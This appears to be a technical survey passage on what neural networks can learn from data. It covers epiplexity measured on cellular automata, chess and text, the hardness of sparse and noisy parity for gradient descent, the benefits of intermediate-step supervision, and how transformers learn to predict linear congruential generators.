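To compare rules 15, 30 and 54, Finzi and colleagues first ran each automaton for 1,000 steps from random rows of 64 cells, so that patterns found only at the start would die out. They then trained transformers to read a row and predict the row 48 steps later. The transformers had one to nine layers and widths of 16 to 512, and the estimates are for 100 million cells of output.

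With rule 15, the loss quickly reached its minimum, so both epiplexity and time-bounded entropy were low. With rule 30, the loss did not fall, which gave maximal entropy and no epiplexity. With rule 54, the loss kept falling slowly as compute increased, which gave high epiplexity and moderate entropy. The estimate therefore separates three rules that K^t and depth do not.

Under the formal definition, however, the final rows of rule 30 are almost perfectly predictable from the starting rows. A short program that simulates the rule predicts every cell with certainty. It needs 48 updates per cell, while even the smallest network in the experiment performs several thousand operations per token, so the program fits easily within the same compute budget. The measured entropy therefore describes what these networks learned rather than what a program with their compute could predict. Finzi and colleagues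 list the restriction to one architecture and one training method among their sources of error and expect such errors to be minor in most cases, but for rule 30 the error is as large as it can be.

The number of steps seems to matter more than the rule. In another experiment, a transformer learned to predict eight steps of rule 30 perfectly. After eight steps, a cell depends on 17 starting cells, and after 48 it depends on the whole ring. Finzi and colleagues wrote a transformer-style program for a single step, so the architecture can easily represent the rule itself. The failure at 48 steps could mean either that no suitable weights exist or that training could not find them.

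### Prediction in the harder direction

The eight-step experiment also tested the opposite order, in which the model reads the final row and then predicts the starting row. An ideal predictor has the same total loss in either order. The transformer matched this ideal when predicting forward, but a gap remained when predicting backward, at every row length tested. Finzi and colleagues prove that efficient predictors must show such a gap for a one-way permutation, a one-way function that pairs every input with a different output. As n grows, this gap eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of log n.

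They describe rule 30 as believed to be one-way, but eight steps on a fully visible row are easy to undo. Rearranging the formula for the rule gives

left = new value XOR (centre OR right).

Anyone who guesses two adjacent cells of the previous row can therefore compute the cell to their left, then the next, and so on around the ring. There are four possible guesses, so each row has at most four predecessors, and repeating the procedure eight times takes work proportional to the length of the row. The cryptographic theorem does not apply here. The gap more likely arises because the reconstruction runs leftward, one cell at a time, through eight successive rows, whereas the model has few layers and must write its answer from left to right.

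In a related experiment, Finzi and colleagues applied four steps of rule 30 to rows of 32 cells and hid the first h cells of the input from the model, with h between 0 and 5. The total loss on the final row settled at h bits, which is the lowest possible value because the missing cells carry h bits of information. But the compute needed to reach that value grew exponentially with h. We would expect this from a network that tries all 2ʰ ways to fill in the missing cells and discards those that conflict with the output so far. The trend covers at most 32 possibilities, so it illustrates exponential search only on a small scale.

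Epiplexity rose as more cells were hidden. The program that generated the data only had to apply the rule and delete some bits, but a good predictor also had to infer what was missing. Finzi and colleagues quote an example from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, in which a model has to solve the case to predict the murderer's name at the end of a detective story. The story's writer could choose the murderer first and then invent the clues.

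Inference of this kind does not always need exponential search. In another test, each sequence came from a random Markov chain over eight symbols, in which the next symbol depends only on the current one. The model received the table of transition probabilities with some entries missing. Its final loss matched that of a predictor that reads the given probabilities from the table and estimates the missing ones from the sequence so far. Epiplexity was higher when the model needed both strategies than when the table was complete or entirely missing and one strategy was enough.

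### When more compute reveals a simpler rule

More compute usually lets a model extract more structure, but in a further experiment with rule 54, more compute led to less structure being extracted. Some transformers had to predict the row after 64 steps directly. Others, which Finzi and colleagues call looped models, wrote out intermediate rows first, a form of chain of thought. The looped model that wrote 16 rows, one for every four steps of the automaton, did better than direct prediction. Versions with 2, 4 or 8 rows did not, probably because the jumps between rows were too long for writing them out to be worth the extra compute.

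At low compute, the direct models had the shorter total code, and their epiplexity grew with the budget. Finzi and colleagues suggest that these models were learning more about gliders and their collisions. Beyond a certain budget, the looped model had the shorter total code, and both total code length and epiplexity dropped sharply. The looped model had probably learned the simple rule and applied it repeatedly, so it didn't need to store information about gliders.

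The drop shows that low epiplexity does not necessarily mean that little was learned. A model that has found the exact rule can have lower epiplexity than one with a large collection of approximations. Similarly, the rules of chess take a few hundred bytes, and a short program that searches every continuation would play perfectly given exponential time. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, instead stores tens of millions of weights so that it can choose good moves quickly.

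A model can also learn something about a chaotic system when exact prediction is impossible. Finzi and colleagues trained a model on the Lorenz system, three equations whose solutions trace a butterfly-shaped region. The model received the starting point to a precision of 10 bits and had to predict the state 30 Lyapunov times later. A small error grows by a factor of about 2.7 in one Lyapunov time, so the 10 bits are useless after about seven Lyapunov times. The model's loss was almost the same with the starting point as without it, but its samples reproduced the butterfly shape fairly well.

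### Chess, text and images

The order of the data also affected what models learned from real chess games. Finzi and colleagues trained models with 1 million to 160 million weights on games from the website Lichess, using two formats. One listed the moves and then the final board position. The other put the final position first, so the model had to work out which moves might have led to it. The board-first format had higher time-bounded entropy and higher epiplexity, except at small compute budgets, where the two formats were similar on both measures.

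They then fine-tuned a 10-million-weight model of each kind on 50,000 examples of new tasks. The two did equally well on difficult chess puzzles, but the model trained with the board first was clearly better at judging which side was ahead and by how much, which depends on understanding the position. This fits the idea that the harder order led to a better representation of the board, although the comparison covers only two datasets and two tasks.

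In a comparison of 5 billion tokens each of web text, chess games and small images, text had the highest epiplexity, followed by chess. The images contained the most information in total, but more than 99 per cent of it was noise, such as the exact brightness of individual pixels. Qiu and colleagues later found the same order for text and images with their full method, and little structure in random or repeating strings.

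For larger datasets, Finzi and colleagues use scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the losses of many training runs. If the part of the loss that depends on the number of training tokens D has the form (D₀/D)^β, then with unlimited compute the estimated epiplexity of a dataset of D tokens approaches

β/(1 − β) × D₀^β × D^(1−β).

With their constants for a trillion tokens, this comes to about 90 billion bits for text and 5 billion for raw images of 32 by 32 pixels. These figures depend on curves fitted to much smaller runs and on the less rigorous of the two estimates, so only the large difference between text and images is informative.

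### A cipher with one fixed key

A cipher is the clearest example of what the formal definition leaves out. Suppose a dataset contains a million pairs, each a random 128-bit block and its encryption under a good cipher. Every pair uses the same secret 128-bit key, which is a fixed property of the source.

The definition allows any program that is fast enough, including one with the key written into it. Suppose the cipher's code takes 5,000 bits. Adding the 128-bit key makes the program 5,128 bits long. It predicts every encrypted block without error, so its only loss is 128 bits for each random block. A program without the key that treats the encrypted blocks as noise loses 256 bits per pair. Even if that program had a length of zero, the program with the key would have the smaller total of length and loss from the 41st pair on.

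No program can have an expected loss below 128 million bits on the million random blocks. The best total is at most 128 million plus 5,128 bits, so epiplexity and any remaining uncertainty about the encrypted blocks are together at most 5,128 bits. By the formal measure, the 128 million encrypted bits are therefore almost perfectly predictable. But no known efficient learner could find the key of a good modern cipher from such pairs.

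The result changes if the source draws a new key for every dataset. The expected loss is then an average over all keys, and no program written in advance can contain the right one. Efficient programs have to treat the encrypted blocks as noise, as they would the output of a secure generator. The result under this definition therefore depends on whether the key counts as part of the source or part of the sample, even though a learner that receives a single dataset faces the same task in both cases.

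Finzi and colleagues' own proof that high epiplexity exists uses a program with a key written into it. Their data consist of a random input and the output of a pseudorandom function, a keyed function that no efficient test can tell from a random one. They show that for some fixed keys, no very short program can match the one that contains the key. They prove only that epiplexity can grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length, which would be about 40 bits for a trillion bits of data. They note that this is far from the power-law growth they estimate for natural data. The key is also an odd example of learnable structure, because efficient learners cannot recover typical keys.

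They argue that epiplexity improves on V-entropy because one time limit covers both training and prediction. This is true of their estimates, in which the decoder has to repeat the training run, but the definition limits only the running time of the finished program. The program with the key in it contains no training run, so the work of finding the key does not count toward the limit.

A footnote in their paper suggests restricting the allowed models to those that a given training procedure can reach with a given architecture. With this restriction, if training never finds the key, the encrypted blocks count as noise and the definition agrees with the estimate. But the restricted measure can no longer explain why training fails, because computing it requires already knowing what training can reach.

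### What the estimates are good for

The practical case for epiplexity is that models that absorb more structure may be able to reuse it on other tasks. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*, had trained language models on the output of elementary cellular automata and tested them on other tasks. The best results came from automata like rule 54, whose behaviour is complex but not chaotic. The later finding that rule 54 has high epiplexity fits this pattern. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) uses automata whose rules are small neural networks. Training first on 164 million tokens of this data improved later language modelling by up to 6 per cent.

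Finzi and colleagues point out that high epiplexity does not guarantee that the structure is useful, because the measure ignores what the structure is about. Vivekananda, Bettadapura and Subramanian (2026), in *Compositional Objectives*, give an extreme example for a simplified score that other researchers use in place of epiplexity. They construct two representations of the same data with identical scores. A simple classifier sorts the data perfectly using one representation but does no better than chance using the other.

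A more basic limitation is that the estimates come from training runs, so they describe what a model has learned instead of predicting it. Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, tried to make the measure useful during training. They first trained a separate model on each of five large text collections. Models trained on collections with higher epiplexity tended to have better average scores on other tasks, with a correlation of 0.88, but five data points are weak evidence.

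Their selection method, EpiSelect, repeatedly fits a scaling law to the loss on each kind of text, uses the curves to forecast which kinds would add the most epiplexity with further training, and draws more data from those. With 1.3 billion weights, models trained this way averaged 43.3 per cent on ten language tasks, compared with 42.8 for the best rival method and 42.2 without selection. At 124 million weights, the advantage over the rival was only 0.1 points, well within the variation between runs.

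Su and colleagues also trained a text generator to write data that would raise a second model's epiplexity. The reward was the drop in the second model's loss on all the text generated so far. When they instead rewarded text that an existing model found easy to predict, the generator became repetitive, and when they measured progress only on the newest batch, it drifted towards noise. The epiplexity reward avoided both problems. After fine-tuning, the second model's average on a set of language tasks rose from 73.9 to 76.7. But text from a generator that received no training raised the average to 76.0, and the differences between generators were small compared with the variation between runs. The method brought no improvement when it started from random weights instead of a pretrained model.

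EpiSelect can make forecasts only after training has produced a loss curve to extrapolate, and its forecasts assume that the curve will continue smoothly. Finzi and colleagues make a similar assumption when they analyse how epiplexity grows with compute, but mention sudden improvements as an exception. If the curve has been flat so far, EpiSelect forecasts no gain, whether the data are pure noise or contain a rule the network would learn with more training.

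## Sparse parity: a short rule that gives gradients almost no signal

The secret-positions rule is formally called sparse parity. The label indicates whether an odd number of k secret positions in a random n-bit string hold a 1. In the earlier example with ten billion possible sets, n is 50 and k is 10, and applying the rule takes nine XOR operations. When a network trains on these labels, its loss can stay flat for almost the whole run and then drop suddenly, or it can never drop.

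An algorithm designed for this kind of rule finds the secret set easily. Let c₁ be 1 if position 1 is in the set and 0 otherwise, and define c₂, c₃ and so on in the same way. Each labelled string then gives a linear equation in these unknowns, in an arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. Suppose n is 3, the strings 110 and 011 have label 1, and 111 has label 0. The equations are c₁ + c₂ = 1, c₂ + c₃ = 1 and c₁ + c₂ + c₃ = 0. The first and third together give c₃ = 1, the second then gives c₂ = 0, and the first gives c₁ = 1, so the secret positions are 1 and 3. Gaussian elimination solves such systems in about n³ steps, or 125,000 for fifty positions. Fifty random examples may not be enough, because some of their equations may follow from earlier ones, but with sixty the chance that the set is still undetermined is below one in a thousand.

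### Why a nearly correct guess looks wrong

Suppose a learner guesses a set that shares nine of its ten positions with the secret one. Its prediction differs from the label exactly when the two unshared positions hold different bits, which happens half the time. The guess is therefore right half the time, just like a guess with no correct positions, so its accuracy doesn't reveal that it is close. *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (2025) gives a short calculation showing that the correlation between any two different parities is exactly zero on uniformly random strings.

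Michael Kearns turned this observation into a theorem about a broad class of algorithms. In the statistical query model, the learner submits a function φ(x, y) of a string and its label, with values between −1 and 1, and receives a number within some tolerance τ of the function's true average. It never sees individual examples. Each slope in a gradient is also an average, over examples, of a function of the string and the label, so gradient descent with imprecise gradients fits the model. Gaussian elimination does not, because it needs the exact equation from each example.

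The lower bound takes only a few steps. Write the label y as +1 or −1. Since y has only two values, every query has the form

φ(x, y) = a(x) + y·b(x).

The average of a(x) does not depend on the secret set, so only the average of y·b(x), which is the correlation between b and the secret parity, carries information about it. Because the parities are uncorrelated with one another, the squares of b's correlations with all of them add up to at most 1, so at most 1/τ² parities can have a correlation larger than τ. For every other parity, the average of a(x) alone is an acceptable reply, so one query rules out at most 1/τ² candidates.

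With a tolerance of 0.01, each query rules out at most 10,000 of the ten billion sets, so the learner needs about a million queries. Estimating one average to within 0.01 takes about 10,000 examples. If each query uses fresh examples, the total is ten billion examples, and a different tolerance gives the same total. When the secret can be any subset of the n positions, there are 2ⁿ candidates, and *From Approximation to Emergence* states that, in general, the learner needs exponentially many queries or an exponentially small tolerance. Kim and Suzuki proved a version for gradients averaged over a finite dataset, provided that the model processes each example separately.

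### Progress that the loss does not show

For a fixed k, the number of candidate sets grows only as nᵏ, so small secret sets can be found. In 2022, *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* reported training runs on strings of 10 to 30 bits with two to four secret positions. A wide range of networks solved every combination of string length and number of secret positions within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the trials at the best learning rate. The number of steps grew roughly as n raised to a power proportional to k, though the exponent was larger for longer strings. In most cases the error stayed near 50 per cent for a long time and then fell quickly.

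The networks did not find the answer by random search. If training were trying sets at random, a few lucky runs would succeed almost at once, but none did in a million trials. Runs that started from the same weights but saw different data took about the same time to succeed. Beyond a certain point, widening the network did not speed up training, whereas a random search would go faster with more neurons in parallel.

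A single neuron shows where the signal comes from. If we write the bits as +1 and −1, the label is the product of the k secret bits. A neuron that starts with equal weights acts as a majority vote, active when at least half the bits are +1. The slope for weight i depends on the average of the label times bit i over the strings that activate the neuron. This product has k − 1 bits if position i is secret, because bit i cancels one factor of the label, and k + 1 bits otherwise. For even k, a majority vote correlates slightly more with a product of k − 1 bits than with one of k + 1, so the secret positions have slightly larger slopes.

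This gap shrinks as n^(−(k−1)/2), and detecting it above the sampling noise takes on the order of n^(k−1) examples. Doubling the string length multiplies the number of examples needed by about 8 when k is 4 and by about 512 when k is 10.

With enough data, the weights on the secret positions grow a little more than the others at each step, long before the predictions improve. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* proves, for a simplified network, that nearly all the training time passes before the error drops below 49 per cent. The loss shows no progress during this time, but the largest change in any weight since the start of training does, and it distinguishes these runs from runs on pure noise.

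### Parity without a secret

The statistical query bound applies when the secret is drawn from many candidates, so it does not explain why networks also fail on full parity, in which every position counts. There is only one full parity for each n, and its description is shorter than that of almost any sparse parity. This classical bound also lets an adversary choose the errors in the replies to queries, whereas the errors in real training are random.

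Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, dealt with both gaps for a standard network with one hidden layer and random starting weights, trained with random noise added to each gradient step. They proved that, for any fixed set S of positions, the network's correlation with the parity on S stays exponentially close to zero unless the number of steps or some other parameter is exponential in the size of S. The network could represent the parity with only |S| + 1 hidden neurons.

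At random weights, each slope measures the correlation between the parity and a weighted majority vote. Shoshani and Shamir prove that the average square of this correlation is below 6e^(−|S|/4). The slopes are so small that the added noise dominates, and the weights move at random. The equal weights in the single-neuron example are an exception, because a plain majority vote has much larger correlations. Because its constants are loose, the theorem gives no guarantee for a run of a thousand steps unless the set has more than about 120 positions.

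A network can also fail to learn full parity without getting stuck in a bad local minimum. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) studies a tree-shaped model that can represent full parity and proves that its loss has no misleading minima of the relevant kind. A path to lower loss always exists from a half-learned state, but the loss is so flat at the start of the path that gradient descent gets almost no signal.

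### Staircases and reused batches

Other functions of the same bits can be much easier to learn. An example is x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, with bits written as +1 and −1. This function correlates with x₁ alone, so a network can learn x₁ quickly. Once it has x₁, it can use the second term to find x₂, and then the third to find x₃. The product x₁x₂x₃ on its own has no simpler terms that would let the network learn the bits one at a time.

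Leap complexity measures this difference. It is the smallest m for which a function's terms can be ordered so that each adds at most m new variables. The staircase has a leap of 1, the bare product has a leap of 3, and a parity on k positions has a leap of k. *Robust Learning of Multi-index Models via Iterative Subspace Approximation* (2025) gives the corresponding definition for continuous inputs. According to *Survey on Algorithms for multi-index models* (2025), local gradient methods learn a class of generalised staircases with leap m from about n^(m−1) examples. The staircase and the bare product have almost the same length and running time, so K^t and logical depth hardly distinguish them. Leap complexity does, and it can be computed before training.

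Newer work has found faster ways to learn many functions with a large leap. If a learner first transforms the label, for example by squaring it, correlations can appear that were absent before. *The Generative Leap* (2025) defines an exponent that allows for such transformations and proves that it is never larger than the older one. For Gaussian inputs and targets that depend on only a few directions, the number of examples an efficient learner needs grows as n raised to half this exponent. *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (2025) notes that the exponent is at most 2 for almost all common targets of this type, so an efficient learner needs about n examples.

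Ordinary training can produce the transformation by accident. *From Information to Generative Exponent* (2025) analyses two gradient steps on the same batch. The first step makes the weights depend on the labels. In the second step, the label y then appears inside the neuron's nonlinear function, so the slope contains terms in y² and y³. With a large enough learning rate, this can reduce the number of examples needed to learn a polynomial target from a higher power of n to about n. *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (2026) obtains the same figure but cautions that reusing batches may not be optimal for harder targets.

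This trick doesn't help with parity, because the label is always +1 or −1, so y² is always 1 and y³ is just y. Repeated training on the same data can still help in other ways. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, some networks trained on far fewer than nᵏ examples memorised the training set first and learned the sparse parity only much later, a pattern known as grokking. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) cites a conjecture that the optimal number of samples is on the order of n^(k/2), which is still far more than elimination needs when k is large.

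### A network that can learn anything learnable

Gradient descent can learn parities with many secret positions, given a suitable network and initial weights. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, proved that if any efficient algorithm can learn a class of functions from examples, then so can gradient descent on a suitable network of polynomial size. They construct the initial weights so that training emulates the chosen algorithm, which for parities could be Gaussian elimination. These weights do not depend on which function is to be learned. Training uses one example per step, and the result holds even with a moderate amount of noise in the gradients.

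They also proved that no such construction works when each gradient is a noisy average over a very large batch. Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, showed how this limit depends on batch size and precision. Let b be the batch size and ρ the precision to which the computer rounds each slope. If bρ is below 1/8, gradient descent on a suitable network can imitate any learner that works from examples. If b is much larger than log n/ρ², gradient descent can do no more than a statistical query algorithm. The difference arises because a precise enough average over a small batch still reveals details of individual examples. For example, if each of 512 examples contributes 0 or 1 to an average, a precision finer than 1/512 gives the exact count of 1s.

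For batches of 512, the universal result requires precision finer than 1/4,096, or 12 binary digits. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic keeps about 24 significant binary digits, so the statistical query bound does not strictly apply to many real training runs.

Gradient descent fails on large parities with any network if it uses coarse averages. With random starting weights, it fails for the networks that Shoshani and Shamir analysed, and experiments suggest that it also fails for other standard designs. Abbe and Sandon's construction succeeds because its starting weights were designed to encode a suitable learning algorithm. Random weights are not expected to contain such an algorithm, for example Gaussian elimination.

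### Biased inputs

Changing the data can remove the barrier while the rule stays the same. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* cites several proofs that networks learn parities efficiently when the input strings are not uniformly random. Suppose each bit is 1 only 10 per cent of the time. In the +1 and −1 notation, with 0 written as +1, each bit then has an average μ of 0.8. The covariance between the label and a single bit is

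μ^(k−1)(1 − μ²)

if the bit is secret, and zero if it is not. For ten secret positions this comes to about 0.05, and a few thousand examples are enough to pick out all ten. With uniform bits, μ is zero and the signal vanishes.

A curriculum can therefore start with strings that are mostly zeros, where each correct position correlates with the label on its own, and move on to uniform strings once the network relies on the right positions.

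### Supervised intermediate steps

A second remedy is to show the learner partial answers. After the input, the training text can list the first secret bit, then the parity of the first two secret bits, and so on up to the final label. The first of these tokens always equals one input bit and matches every other input bit only half the time. Each later token is the XOR of the token before it and one new input bit, so the learner only has to find the right pair among fewer than sixty earlier tokens. The ten searches together cover fewer than 14,000 candidates, compared with ten billion when the text gives only the final label.

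Wies and colleagues proved in 2023 that recurrent networks learn parities efficiently from such data, and Kim and Suzuki extended the result to a one-layer transformer. Kim and Suzuki arrange the secret bits in a tree and multiply them in pairs, so every intermediate token is the product of two earlier ones. At the start of training, the transformer spreads its attention evenly and approximately squares the average of all earlier tokens, which produces a term for the product of every pair. Only the correct pair's product correlates with the target, so the gradient points to those two positions, and a single large update can fix the attention on them.

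This proof assumes teacher forcing, meaning that during training the model is given the correct earlier steps instead of its own. Kim and Suzuki also achieved efficient learning without teacher forcing by adding data that let the model check its own steps. The number of updates still grows only logarithmically.

*Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (Malach, 2023) shows that even a linear next-token predictor can learn any function that a computer can evaluate efficiently, if the training texts spell out the computation. For parities, O(log n) intermediate tokens are enough, compared with O(n) in the result of Wies and colleagues. Malach calls the number of intermediate tokens required the length complexity. Skipping steps shortens the text, but each remaining step is then a parity on more bits, and the resources needed to learn it grow exponentially with the number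 of bits. The learner no longer has to discover the computation, but whoever writes the training texts must already know how to do it.

Written steps also give the model more serial computation when it runs, which could explain the whole benefit. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) separates the two effects. Small transformers trained only on final answers did no better than chance on parity beyond eight bits. Others received a running target at every position during training but wrote no steps, and 15 of 18 such runs solved the task. The extra targets were therefore usually enough to make the rule learnable without extra steps at run time.

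A model can also train on written steps and then learn to answer without them. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) proves that a simplified one-layer transformer can learn a hidden parity from explicit steps and, after a curriculum that gradually removes them, output the answer directly. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves a similar result for a transformer with log₂k layers when the parity depends on a fixed fraction of the string's bits, using batches slightly larger than n² at each stage. Training can therefore reach weights that compute the parity in one pass, but only with the help of intermediate targets.

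### The globality barrier

In *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues proposed a measure called the globality degree, which covers these cases and applies to any kind of sequence. It is the smallest number of input tokens that, together with a count of how often each token occurs, give appreciable information about the answer. For a parity on k positions, with k at most n/2, the globality degree is k, because any k − 1 bits are independent of the label. With the running parities written out, it falls to 2.

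They conjecture that an ordinary transformer can efficiently learn to beat chance on a task if and only if its globality stays constant as the input grows. They prove that efficient learning fails when globality grows for a variant of another task, deciding whether marked points on a graph lie on the same loop. In the basic version, the graph is either two loops of n points or one loop of 2n. A transformer with 10 million weights failed to learn this version in 100,000 training steps once n reached 7. It learned the task easily when the training text traced the path point by point.

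Abbe and colleagues proved that a scratchpad does not remove the barrier for the same loop task if its contents are unsupervised. But easier problems can guide what a model writes. In *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026), a model trains on a curriculum of increasingly long parities and forms its own internal tokens. Each phase provides labels only for its own parity, but the token the model learned in one phase serves as an intermediate step in the next. This worked much better than the same curriculum without the tokens.

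Like leap complexity, globality depends only on the data, so it can be worked out before training, but it doesn't settle every case. The number of ones in a string determines its full parity, so full parity has a globality of zero, and the conjecture implies that transformers should learn it at least slightly. Yet *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) cites a proof that transformers face a very steep loss landscape on this task. The paper's own error bound grows exponentially with string length when the transformer answers in a single pass, but only linearly when it uses a chain of thought.

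### When correct steps disagree

Real collections of worked solutions come from many people, who reach the same answers in different ways. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (Joshi, Magen and colleagues, April 2026) examines whether such mixtures keep the advantage of intermediate steps, using functions that are easy to learn from one source's steps but hard to learn from answers alone. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the paper proves that learning can remain hard when two sources each contribute correct steps, even if every example names its source. This happens when the learner cannot easily tell from a question which source would have answered it, because its imitation of each source is reliable only on that source's questions. A random mixture without source labels can also be hard to learn from, even though a small sample from any one of its sources would be enough.

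Parity is a benign case. Each source adds the secret bits in its own order, so there are k! possible chains for the same secret. Comparing neighbouring tokens in a chain reveals the values of the secret bits, but in an unknown order. A simple algorithm adds up these values for each example, which makes the order irrelevant, and then checks each input position for correlation with the sum. Only the secret positions are correlated. The algorithm needs on the order of k log n examples, compared with log n for a single source.

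Joshi and colleagues found the same pattern in four-layer transformers trained on 100-bit strings with 50 to 90 secret positions. The models reached full accuracy with either kind of data. The number of examples they needed barely depended on k with a single order, but grew almost in proportion to k with mixed orders.

### Noisy parity

Flipping a small share of the labels at random takes away the advantage of elimination. If 10 per cent of the labels are wrong, a set of fifty equations is entirely correct about once in 200 attempts, so for fifty positions it is still practical to try different sets of examples until one works. For a thousand positions, the chance that every equation in a set is correct is about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶. Elimination also makes the errors worse because it adds equations together. A sum of twenty equations is wrong 49.4 per cent of the time, so it carries almost no information.

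With the noise, each label still carries about half a bit of information, so the minimum number of examples that could identify ten positions out of fifty rises only from about 34 to about 63. But when the secret can be any subset of the positions, the best known algorithm, published by Blum, Kalai and Wasserman in 2003, takes time 2^(O(n/log n)). For sparse secrets, theorists believe that the number of steps must grow as n raised to a power proportional to k, and cryptographers have built several schemes on that belief.

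Noise of 10 per cent hurts gradient descent much less than it hurts elimination, because it shrinks every correlation by only a fifth. If the belief is correct, gradient descent's slow progress on noisy sparse parity is close to the best any algorithm could achieve. Gradient descent looks weak on the clean version only because an exact algebraic method can solve that version.

A model that applies the rule can still be tiny, since it only has to track the running parity and allow for noise in the final label. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) studied a family of simple recurrent models that capture a regularity they had measured in real language models. These models can express noisy parity, so if noisy parity is hard to learn, no efficient algorithm can learn every model in the family from samples of its output.

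A learner can learn the same family efficiently if it can choose prompts and see the model's exact probabilities. For noisy parity, it only needs to submit strings with a single 1. The model gives the label 1 a probability of 90 per cent if the position of that 1 is in the secret set and 10 per cent if it is not, so fifty queries, one per position, reveal the whole set.

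## Weak pseudorandom number generators

The pseudorandom number generators in ordinary software follow short arithmetic rules. Their output often repeats in small ways, and a network can use these repetitions to learn the rule in pieces. Sparse parity on random strings also follows a short rule, but a learner gets no sign that a guess is nearly right.

### Linear generators and their low bits

A linear congruential generator, or LCG, computes each number from the one before:

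next number = (a × current number + c) mod m,

where "mod m" means taking the remainder after division by m. The multiplier a, the increment c and the modulus m stay fixed, and the first number is the seed. With m = 16, a = 5, c = 3 and a seed of 1, the second number is 5 × 1 + 3 = 8. The third is 5 × 8 + 3 = 43, which leaves a remainder of 11. The table continues the sequence until it returns to 1.

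| Number | 1 | 8 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 12 | 15 | 14 | 9 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 13 | 4 | 7 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number mod 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Number mod 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Number mod 8 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 7 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 7 | 6 |

The sequence visits all 16 values before it repeats, but its last bit alternates, its last two bits repeat every four steps, and its last three repeat every eight. Carries in addition and multiplication only move left, so the lowest k bits never depend on the bits above them. They form a smaller LCG with modulus 2ᵏ, which must repeat within 2ᵏ steps.

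A predictor can therefore copy the last three bits of the next number from the number eight places before it. Skipping steps also makes the sequence simpler. Taking every fourth number in the table, starting from the first, gives 1, 5, 9, 13, which increases by 4 each time.

Anyone who knows the modulus can do much better with algebra. The first three numbers, 1, 8 and 11, differ by 7 and then by 3, so 7a ≡ 3 (mod 16). Since 7 × 7 = 49 ≡ 1 (mod 16), multiplying both sides by 7 gives a ≡ 21 ≡ 5 (mod 16), so a = 5. Then c = 8 − 5 = 3. When m is a power of two and the sequence visits every value, three consecutive numbers are always enough to find a and c, however large m is.

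### Unseen multipliers and unseen moduli

In *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on sequences from many LCGs and tested them on generators whose multipliers and increments never occurred in training. The transformers therefore had to infer these constants from the earlier numbers in each test sequence.

In the easier task, all sequences had the same modulus, m. A transformer with one layer and one attention head learned it for m = 2,048. An attention head is the part of a transformer that fetches information from earlier positions. For moduli from 2¹⁶ to 2³², the researchers used two layers and wrote each number in base 256, lowest digit first. The training set had about a million sequences of 512 numbers, one sequence for each pairing of 1,024 multipliers with 1,024 increments.

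The number of earlier outputs the model needed for perfect accuracy grew roughly as m^0.25, where m is the modulus, so it doubled when m became 16 times larger. This estimate uses the best of five runs at each modulus. At 2³², only one of the five runs reached 100 per cent accuracy and stayed there. Generators whose multipliers specialists had selected for good statistical properties were harder to predict than those with arbitrary multipliers. The algebraic method needs three outputs at any modulus, so the networks must have been using a different method.

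In the harder task, the model also had to predict sequences whose modulus it had not seen. After training on 32,768 moduli between 1,024 and 65,536, a six-layer model with about 76 million weights could do this for moduli up to 2¹⁶. The context it needed for 60 per cent accuracy grew as the modulus m raised to a power between 0.24 and 0.33. Performance also depended on the base in which the numbers were written. Base 256 worked better for moduli that were powers of two, and base 243 (3⁵) worked better for powers of three. Changing the base adds very little to a program's length or running time, so it barely affects K^t, but it can make the short periods easier for a network to find.

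The models first learned to copy sequences that repeated within the context. Later, they suddenly learned to predict sequences with longer periods, and their accuracy on unseen moduli rose at the same time. Models trained only on short-period sequences never generalised, while those trained only on long-period sequences did so without the delay.

### What the linear models learned

Tao and colleagues then examined the one-layer model for m = 2,048, which is 2¹¹. A transformer represents each token by a vector called an embedding. These vectors varied most along a direction that separated odd numbers from even ones, and the next two directions grouped the numbers by their remainder mod 4. The model received each number as a single token, with no information about its digits, so it had learned the binary digits itself.

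To predict the next number, the attention head relied most on the number 2ᵏ steps back, using the largest k that fit in the context. With 200 numbers available, that is 128 steps, which gives the lowest seven of the eleven bits. Weaker links to other positions helped with the remaining four. Cutting every link except the strongest left the model able to copy the low bits but not to predict the high ones. This method explains why accuracy jumped each time the context length reached another power of two.

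For a modulus such as 7,776 (2⁵ × 3⁵), the model effectively factorised it and used base-2 and base-3 digits in the same way. The model for unseen moduli could not rely on one factorisation, so different heads in its first layer grouped numbers by their remainders for different small factors. Removing the head for mod 14 destroyed the model's accuracy on the base-7 digits when the modulus was 2,352 (2⁴ × 3 × 7²).

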